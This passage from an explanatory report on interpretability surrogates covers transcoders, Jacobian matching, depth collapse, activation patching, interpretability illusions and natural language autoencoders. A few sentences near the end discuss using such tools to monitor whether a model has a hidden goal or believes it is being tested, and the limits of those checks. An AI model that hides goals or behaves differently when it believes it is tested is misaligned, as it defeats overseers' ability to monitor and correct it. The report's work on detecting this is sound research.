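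### Jacobian matching

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. For the first three numbers at *p*, the Jacobians of the original and the datapoint feature are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three.

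Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Here, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of computation. Olah instead picks a random direction *v* and compares how the two outputs change after a small step along it. The average of ‖*J*_MLP *v* − *J*_TC *v*‖² over many random directions is proportional to the full penalty, and each comparison takes little computation.

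With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also satisfy the new penalty while still relying on memorised points. For example, a feature whose activation is ReLU(10*x* − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at *x* = 1, so it barely changes the output and adds little to a penalty on total activation. But its slope there is 10, so the transcoder could use such features to correct its Jacobian. Olah reports that a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features helps significantly. He also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

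A surrogate can match the network's Jacobian too closely, even when the match is genuine. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network may spread a single concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the concept and nine weak ones for the side effects. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would copy interference that readers don't want in an explanation. He therefore recommends pushing the transcoder's and the network's Jacobians closer together without requiring them to be equal, but it isn't clear how to tell harmless interference from a real part of the mechanism.

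Jacobian matching is still a test of behaviour, since it compares how two layers respond to inputs very close to the training data. Two layers that compute the same function throughout a region have the same Jacobian there, whatever their units. For example, |*x*| also equals 2 ReLU(*x*) − *x*, which uses one ReLU unit and a direct connection from the input. Its slope is −1 below zero and 1 above, the same as in the two-unit version. Jacobian matching can remove a memorised point, but it can't show which of the two versions a network uses.

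### How well real transcoders match

Transcoders for real language models are far from matching the original's Jacobian. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely resemble single neurons of the original. The remaining features alone had a similarity of only about 0.05. Interference would lower these figures even for a good transcoder, but it seems unlikely to explain why the remaining features contribute almost nothing.

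Making transcoders larger may not bring their mechanism closer to the original's. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, found that Jacobian similarity appeared to fall as transcoders grew, in the same 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the original may respond in many more. The paper proposes replacing single features with small linear maps, each of which can cover many directions. Surrogates built this way had substantially higher Jacobian similarity, which was also more stable as they grew.

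Transcoders may get addition right by a different mechanism from the language model's. They break addition into features such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", like entries in a table of memorised sums. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. The table gives correct answers but leaves out the structure that lets one transformation handle many sums.

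Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model with known units on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active at any position, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors. This is the kind of description a transcoder should find. The researchers trained a transcoder with the same number of features and the same number active. Its normalised squared error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between each true output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

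This average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, while the reconstruction error depends mostly on common ones, so the features that matter most may be more accurate than the 0.709 average. But the score also uses each neuron's best match among thousands of features, which may inflate it. Even so, a transcoder trained under nearly ideal conditions reconstructed a layer very well without recovering many of the layer's parts.

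### A two-step computation done in one

Such errors may stay small because transcoders have to reproduce the original network's state after every layer as well as its final output. Olah points out that if two sorting algorithms must have the same memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. But this reasoning depends on each step starting from the result of the one before. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, so the transcoder can produce a later state without using the states in between.

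Lange and colleagues show that this can happen. They built a network by hand to compute (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four units:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

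If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* = 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, both *e* and *f* are zero. So *e* + *f* is 1 when the first XOR is true, and *g* + *h* is 1 when the second is. The second layer has one unit, which is on only if both XORs are true:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Only 16 inputs are possible, and four of them make the whole expression true. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16, with 32 features available in each layer. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure it never activated any second-layer feature. Its first-layer features wrote the value of *i* directly.

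Someone who read this transcoder as a description of the network would conclude that the second layer performs no computation of its own. But the real network cannot produce *i* when the second-layer unit is ablated, and blocking that unit's access to the first layer's results also breaks the computation. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, learned a second-layer feature that reads *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, as the original unit does.

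### Why the shortcut is cheaper

The transcoder's training loss explains the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues use a sparsity penalty of the form

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_j \tanh\big(\kappa\,\|W_j^{\ell}\|\,a_j^{\ell}\big),$$

where *a* is a feature's activation and *W* is a single long vector made by joining everything the feature writes to every layer. The product ‖*W*‖*a* is therefore the length of the feature's total output, and κ is a constant.

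For the input with *a* and *c* true and *b* and *d* false, the values of *e*, *g* and *i* should all be 1. The table compares three ways to reconstruct these values, with κ and λ both set to 1.

| Features used | Number active | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One each for *e*, *g* and *i*, as in the original | 3 | 3 tanh(1) = 2.28 |
| One for *e* and *g* together, and one for *i* | 2 | tanh(√2) + tanh(1) = 1.65 |
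| One first-layer feature for all three | 1 | tanh(√3) = 0.94 |

The feature in the last row could activate when *a* − *b* + *c* − *d* exceeds 3, which happens for this input and none of the other 15. Merging *e* and *g* is the same kind of saving as Olah's datapoint feature, and any transcoder can do it. Only a cross-layer transcoder can merge *i* as well, because *i* belongs to a later layer.

Two parts of the formula keep the penalty for merging low. A feature that writes one unit to each of ten layers has a joined vector of length √10, or about 3.2, while ten separate features would have a total length of 10. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so once a feature is clearly active, writing more adds almost nothing to the penalty. Training favors merging even more strongly in transcoders that simply limit the number of active features, because extra writing adds no penalty at all.

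On the remaining inputs, a full lookup table would need as many active features as the faithful version, one when only one XOR is true and none when neither is. The table would need 12 features in total, and 32 are available. The trained transcoder learned a smaller table with eight features, four for the true cases and four that detect when one of the XORs is false.

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to measure the length written to each layer separately and add the lengths up. The calculation above suggests that whether this works depends on where the lengths are added. If they are added inside the tanh, the penalty for the one-feature solution is tanh(√2 + 1), or 0.98, hardly more than before. If each layer has its own tanh, the penalty rises to 1.65, and skipping the second layer no longer reduces it. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, adding the lengths together made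 little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would reduce the compute needed for training and prevent long jumps, but it would still allow short ones, including the one in this example.

### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Lange and colleagues use the term "depth collapse" for the movement of computation into early features. A real language model has no known circuit to compare with, so they looked for indirect signs of depth collapse.

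They trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with similar settings and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the ordinary version, the number was similar across layers, although all its layers were trained together. The difference therefore seems to come from allowing features to write across layers rather than from GPT-2 itself.

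They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts. With ordinary transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the model's top prediction. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so other differences in training may partly explain the result.

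One prompt shows how far the explanations can diverge. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which Gemma has memorised. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, the prediction "sell" comes partly from features for words about selling and partly from features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features aren't specific to the licence, since they activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph, which mostly links the prediction to features for individual tokens. The ordinary transcoder graph therefore suggests that the model combines general grammar with a little memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it only looks up a memorised text.

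Lange and colleagues caution that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup for the licence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder has the right mechanism and the intermediate steps in the ordinary transcoders aren't real. They also didn't study attention. Their toy network may make the shortcut look easier than it is. With 20 XORs instead of two, a lookup table would need 2²⁰, or about a million, features for the true cases alone, while a network built in the same two steps would need only 41 units.

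Later results partly support the theory. In a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues found 13.8 active features in layer 3, more than one would expect for a layer that is easy to reconstruct. They found only 0.9 in the last of the 36 layers, and they attribute both counts to features that write to later layers. But the count peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, so unlike the one for GPT-2, this transcoder doesn't have most of its active features in the early layers.

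Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two other cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They suggest that the cross-layer connections may be unfaithful, but call this evidence preliminary. A concept that the original network itself builds up over several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

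Cross-layer transcoders were designed to avoid repeating the same concept in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders' graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph lacks this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original network, the cross-layer graph leaves out a real step.

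If several layers only strengthen the same feature, one feature can reasonably stand for all of them. If one layer computes something that the next transforms, the surrogate should keep the two steps separate. Lange and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by blocking the signal between the layers in the original network. The behaviour should survive only in the first case.

### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

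Some researchers care about an unfaithful mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The risk of such predictions is a large part of why Ameisen and colleagues and Olah worry about unfaithful mechanisms. A transcoder with no error on its training data may still have learned a different function, and the difference would show when the inputs change, as it did for the simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues tested.

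The XOR network and the lookup table described above agree on all 16 intended inputs but can disagree on others, because the network adds up its intermediate results and the table doesn't. If *a* = 1.4, *b* = −1.4 and *c* = *d* = 1, the network computes *e* = 1.8 and *g* = *h* = 0, so *i* = 0.8, even though the second XOR is false. The table returns 0, because *a* − *b* + *c* − *d* is only 2.8.

Others hold that a transcoder's purpose is to show how the original network solves a task, step by step, since the original already produces the outputs. Lange and colleagues, for instance, want to know whether a model that answers a maths problem calculates the result or recalls it, and whether its written reasoning reflects what it computed.

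In most practical cases the two sides would run the same experiments, because nobody can test a language model on every input, and knowing the mechanism helps predict its behavior on the untested ones. A surrogate that matches the network on every possible input would separate the two views. The lookup table would be such a surrogate if the XOR network accepted only its 16 intended inputs.

As long as the network stays the same, the table is as good as the original for predicting what the network will return, and may be easier to read. This no longer holds once someone changes the network. Suppose an engineer wants to save memory by removing units. The transcoder shows the second layer as idle, but removing that layer's only unit destroys the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly argues that if a surrogate has a different form from the original's weights, it is hard to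 know how editing those weights will change the model's behaviour.

Someone who cares about prediction can reply that predicting the effects of edits is prediction too. That is a sensible extension, but in making it they concede most of the disagreement, because a surrogate that predicts the effect of every possible edit, as well as every output, has to represent much of the original network's internal structure.

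The opposing view correctly rejects the lookup table as an account of how the network works, but it is hard to decide which differences in mechanism should count. The two formulas for |*x*| have identical outputs and slopes, but one has two ReLU units and the other has one. If that difference makes a surrogate unfaithful, almost any simplification will be unfaithful too, and the only faithful surrogate may be the original network. If it doesn't, one needs to say how closely the surrogate's steps must match the network's. The difference between the formulas matters to someone planning to remove a unit, but not to someone asking whether the network computes absolute values.

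Olah deals with part of this by separating faithfulness from simplicity. A surrogate could describe the true mechanism clumsily, for example by using many separate features for something that varies continuously. That makes the explanation harder to understand but not false. The distinction is useful but not always easy to apply. It is unclear, for instance, whether the table of memorised sums is a clumsy description of the model's arithmetic or a different way of doing arithmetic.

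More input-output tests don't necessarily show whether a surrogate uses the same mechanism as the network. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* trained tiny networks to compute a single XOR and checked every possible subset of their neurons. Several subsets gave the right answer on all four inputs. Further tests with added noise and much larger input values didn't clearly identify the best subset. In a network trained almost without noise, one subset handled noise better, while another handled large values better.

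How much the mechanism matters depends on the claim. A surrogate known to match a model on every input could show whether the model ever gives out a certain password, even if the surrogate worked quite differently. Perfect agreement on outputs isn't enough, however, to show that the model's written reasoning led to its answer.

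## How can one test whether the two work the same way inside?

Researchers can compare mechanisms more directly by using the surrogate to predict what a change inside the original network will do, then making the change and checking the result. Ablating the second-layer unit in the XOR network was a simple test of this kind.

Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that fit ordinary inputs equally well. To find out whether a bank's network relies on income or on a correlated postcode, one can change its internal value for postcode and leave its value for income alone.

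### Perturbing features

Ameisen and colleagues test their attribution graphs by reversing a transcoder feature's contribution in the original model and observing how later features and the output respond. They can do this because each feature writes in a known direction. In the acronym example, the features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed features that promote words starting with "DA". Reversing either group in the model weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph.

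Arithmetic gives a more precise test. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the other stayed mostly intact. The model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph was therefore a better guide to which path would change than to the new answer.

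In a more systematic test of the graphs, the researchers also ablated every feature in the graph for each of 20 prompts. They compared the feature's influence on each later feature, as calculated from the graph, with the actual change in that later feature's activation. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72. The comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

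In a stricter test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the two models' internal states changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is relative to the squared size of the original's change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so nearly all of the error would come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

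The errors compounded over more layers. The direction became gradually less accurate, and the size became badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps certain scaling factors fixed, while the original recalculates them after each change. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence of a feature's effects a few layers later than of its effects at the end of a long chain.

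Some of these tests are also easier to pass than they seem. The researchers held attention fixed during the interventions, so a graph couldn't fail for leaving out a change in where the model attends. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a linear calculation that the graph already contains. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Inhibiting A will almost automatically inhibit B, so only the effects on C and the word test the explanation. The correlation of 0.72 probably includes some of these near-automatic successes.

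If a cross-layer feature writes to layers 2 and 3, layer 2 of the original model may help cause the layer 3 output, so adding the feature's contribution at both layers could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model run normally after that. In their case studies, they usually tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which could make a weak mechanism look stronger than it is.

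### Swapping values between inputs

Reversing a feature may push the model into a state it would never normally reach. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead replaces an activation with one the model produced on another real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and records one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the recorded activation substituted for that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

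The same method can test a surrogate that describes the computation in a few named steps. One swaps a variable in the surrogate, swaps the matching activation in the network, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. A score of 100% means the two matched on every swap tried, though other swaps could still reveal a difference.

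A network usually represents a concept along some direction in its activations, not in a component of its own. To swap only what lies along a direction *v* of length 1, one replaces the activation *h*_B with

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v,$$

where *h*_A is the activation on the other input. Distributed alignment search finds such a direction by gradient descent, adjusting *v* until the swaps have the effect one is looking for.

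### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

According to Makelov and colleagues, a swap can have the right effect even if the network never uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* using three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad f(x) = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also holds the number, but nothing uses that unit. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

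Suppose the input is 1 and the swapped-in value comes from a run with input 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which does not affect the output, and used it to switch on the second, which is normally off. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the output is the same as it would be if the network stored its number in that direction.

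They report the same thing in GPT-2. For sentences like the one about Tiffany and Sean, distributed alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found illusory directions for facts such as the location of a landmark. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't store it.

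To detect illusions, Makelov et al. (2023) remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read and repeat the swap. If most of the effect disappears, they judge the direction illusory. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that the genuine direction in the copying network fails this test. That direction is the third unit alone, and swapping it changes the output from 1 to 5. After the removal, the swap changes the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, so the genuine direction does worse on the test.

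Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues also rescale the remaining direction to length 1, and that this makes the problem worse. In this network, rescaling instead removes the problem, because both swaps then return 5. The test flags both directions without rescaling and neither with it, so it fails to distinguish them either way.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They regard a direction that can control the output as a discovery about the network's causal structure, whether or not the network uses it on ordinary inputs. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swaps in MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap closes the gap between the scores of the two names. But if swaps almost never change the model's answer, few people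 would mistake the direction for a good explanation.

Much of this dispute is about what a swap should test. A claim of mechanistic faithfulness is about how the copying network handles ordinary inputs, on which the second unit is always zero. The illusory direction shows one way to control the network, but not how it handles those inputs. Allowing only swaps that produce realistic states wouldn't help, because even the genuine swap produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input can produce. One also needs evidence about what normally writes to the direction and what reads it. Makelov and colleagues gathered such evidence for a different direction, in GPT-2's residual stream, and concluded that it does encode the order of the names.

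### Open models as surrogates for closed ones

All these tests require access to the original's internal states, which most companies don't provide for their best models. Outside researchers often study an open model instead and hope that the results carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. Unlike the other surrogates in this report, an open model isn't built to imitate its target and is no easier to read, so it is useful only because researchers can look inside it.

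The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers computed a model's log-odds, ln *P*(yes) − ln *P*(no), then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. This method requires only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some companies provide even for closed models. The study left out Claude and GPT-5 models because these probabilities aren't available for them.

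Across pairs of models, the median *r*² (squared correlation) was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences. Shuffled effects gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so 0.45 is well above chance but far from full agreement. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead, the median fell to 0.17.

For the open models, they could also compare internal signals. Attention patterns agreed closely, with a median *r*² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's deletion effects. Two models can attend to the same sentence and still use it differently. The researchers also examined the change Δ*z* that a deletion causes in a model's final internal state. Its effect on the log-odds is

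$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\| \cos(\Delta z, v),$$

where *v* is the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Models largely agreed on the size of Δ*z* (0.84) but not on its angle to *v* (0.20). A deletion can therefore disturb two models about equally but push their answers in different directions.

From the first two medians one might conclude that models agree on the answers but not on the reasons. The gap depends heavily on which questions one includes, however:

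| Questions included | *r*² for log-odds | *r*² for deleted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, the log-odds agree partly because most models separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Within either group, that source of agreement is gone and the gap nearly closes. On questions that both models got right, the gap reverses. The reversal also needs caution, because including only those questions narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower *r*².

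An open model can be quite informative about a closed one on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the one-third of cases where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the remaining cases, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer didn't help distinguish the two groups of cases.

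Deleting a sentence is still an intervention on the input, so two models could respond identically to every deletion yet process the remaining sentences by different steps.

### How ablation can mislead

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. This also changes the signals that reach the components inside it, so they run under conditions that would never occur in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacement signals, not because it matches what the model normally does.

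One test compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on two scores. The standard score is the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact model and the ablated one. The second score is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model (for the greater-than task, any valid later year counts). The aim was to find out how often the circuit with the better standard score does worse on the second score.

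The circuit preferred by KL divergence matched the model's answers less often than the other circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four automated methods found the circuits. The test covered four tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. The gap was usually small, averaging 0.9 to 2 percentage points, or about one or two of 100 test prompts. Both scores used replacement signals from other prompts, so some of these reversals may have arisen just because a change in KL divergence need not change the answer.

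A second comparison is stronger evidence for context distortion. Geng and colleagues made variants of the published greater-than circuit by swapping some of its connections for others. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, KL divergence ranked the worse variant higher in 4.4% of pairs. When they were zeros, this rose to 53.4%, and the variant ranked higher did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The circuits and their ranking by answers were the same in both cases, so the choice of replacement must have caused the difference.

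They then took 100 pairs that the standard score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, including on prompts they hadn't used to choose the connections. In 60 of the cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

The result shows that a small part of the context can determine which circuit looks better. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original mistakes, because the researchers tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair, and such a search might overturn some correct rankings too. They caution that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so they use restoration to diagnose errors and don't propose it as a new score. They also acknowledge that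 a circuit can match all of the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

### Bridges between two models

Another approach is to tie the surrogate's internal states to the original's during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) does this with transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore connects to few others, and the circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) transformer that predicts text equally well.

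One such circuit, with only nine connections, predicts whether a string in Python code closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening mark, and another records its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the type of mark determines the prediction.

To explain an existing dense model *f*, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model *g* alongside it and connect the two with bridges before every attention layer and MLP. At each of these points, an encoder *E* translates the dense model's state into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates back. Training then requires hybrid runs to work. For example, the dense model processes the text up to point *k*, and the sparse model takes over from there. If *h*ₖ is the dense model's state at that point, training reduces

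$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g_{>k}(E_k(h_k(x)))\big),$$

and does the same for runs that switch in the other direction. A sparse model that reached the right outputs through unrelated intermediate states would fail as soon as a run switched models. This constrains the states between layers, but a layer of the sparse model could still get from one state to the next in its own way.

Gao and colleagues tried two interventions on small four-layer models. In the first, the input contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They set one value in the sparse model to what it would have been for a single quotation mark, used the bridge to translate the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a value that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, as a line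 starting with "while" does. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was smaller.

The researchers call these results preliminary, and they chose the two values by hand. Makelov and colleagues' objection applies here too. A translated change can alter the dense model's answer by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Another of their results doesn't have this problem, because it needs no changes inside the dense model. One sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use a similar mechanism, though they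 could also fail on long lists for other reasons.

This method is hard to use on larger models, mainly because sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception.

### Descriptions in plain English

A circuit diagram takes effort to read, so Anthropic has developed surrogates that describe a model's state in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced these autoencoders, which use two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions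 that lead to a good reconstruction. For three Claude models, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.2 to 0.4.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation from its description is the wrong test of an explanation. It tests whether the description identifies the activation, but not whether the description is right about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to "sorry", "unfortunately" and similar words, and that it represents a decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score much.

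Some evidence supports this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Chalnev's similar system. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better than the system at classifying the same activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor rewards claims for being close to the right subject, whether or not they are true. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it.

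Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions contain invented details. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, and check their own main findings by other methods. For example, when Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its state mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

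Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where people most want to use the method, such as to find out whether a model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. But the same would happen if the underlying state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks, and nobody has an independent record of the model's beliefs to check the descriptions against.

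Some claims can be checked against an independent record. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by people with nine different native languages to test whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information that is absent from the model's output. Each writer's native language was already recorded, so the descriptions could be checked against it. A correct description shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

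Šekrst and Geld propose that a check should be independent of the explanation, so that a false explanation can fail it. Their example is an experiment from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas internally before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The features came from a transcoder, so the test wasn't fully independent of the surrogate, but the original model produced the answer and could still have answered "Austin".

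The same requirement applies to surrogates that don't use words. If a search selected a direction because swapping along it changes a model's answers, seeing the answers change again on the same examples adds almost no evidence. A better test is to predict something the search didn't use, such as how the swap will affect a different task that relies on the same information.

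## Do equally faithful surrogates tell the same story?

The tests described so far check one surrogate at a time. Two different surrogates fitted to the same network could have the same fidelity score but give different explanations. If the explanations conflict, the score gives no reason to prefer either.

### Two kinds of Rashomon set

Statisticians met this problem first, with models of data. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) imagines two statisticians who each fit a model to the same dataset. Both models pass the usual checks but differ on how the inputs affect the outcome. He called this multiplicity of good models "Rashomon", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give contradictory accounts of one event. The number of candidate models alone makes such multiplicity likely. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting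 models may fit about equally well.

*Can we Agree?* (2023) gives a formal definition. For a class of models *G*, a loss *L* and the best model *g*\*, the Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a margin ε of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}(G, g^*, \varepsilon) = \{\, g \in G : L(g) \le L(g^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Under this definition, the set contains equally accurate models if *L* compares *g* with the true outcomes, and equally faithful surrogates if *L* compares *g* with the outputs of a fixed network *f*. A model can belong to one set and not the other. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate, for example, was the best linear copy of the insurance network but not the best linear model of the costs.

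Having many equally accurate models can be an advantage. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a data scientist can choose one with other good properties, such as fairness. If a bank deploys a readable model from this set, that model makes the decisions, so an explanation read from it is correct. If the bank keeps its network and uses a surrogate to explain it, the network still makes the decisions, so when two surrogates imply conflicting reasons for a refusal, at least one is wrong. The bank can find out which by running its network on new inputs. It can't test models of real repayments this way, because it will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

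### Two correlated inputs

Suppose the bank's network scores applicants by adding their income, *x*₁, to the average income in their postcode, *x*₂:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2.$$

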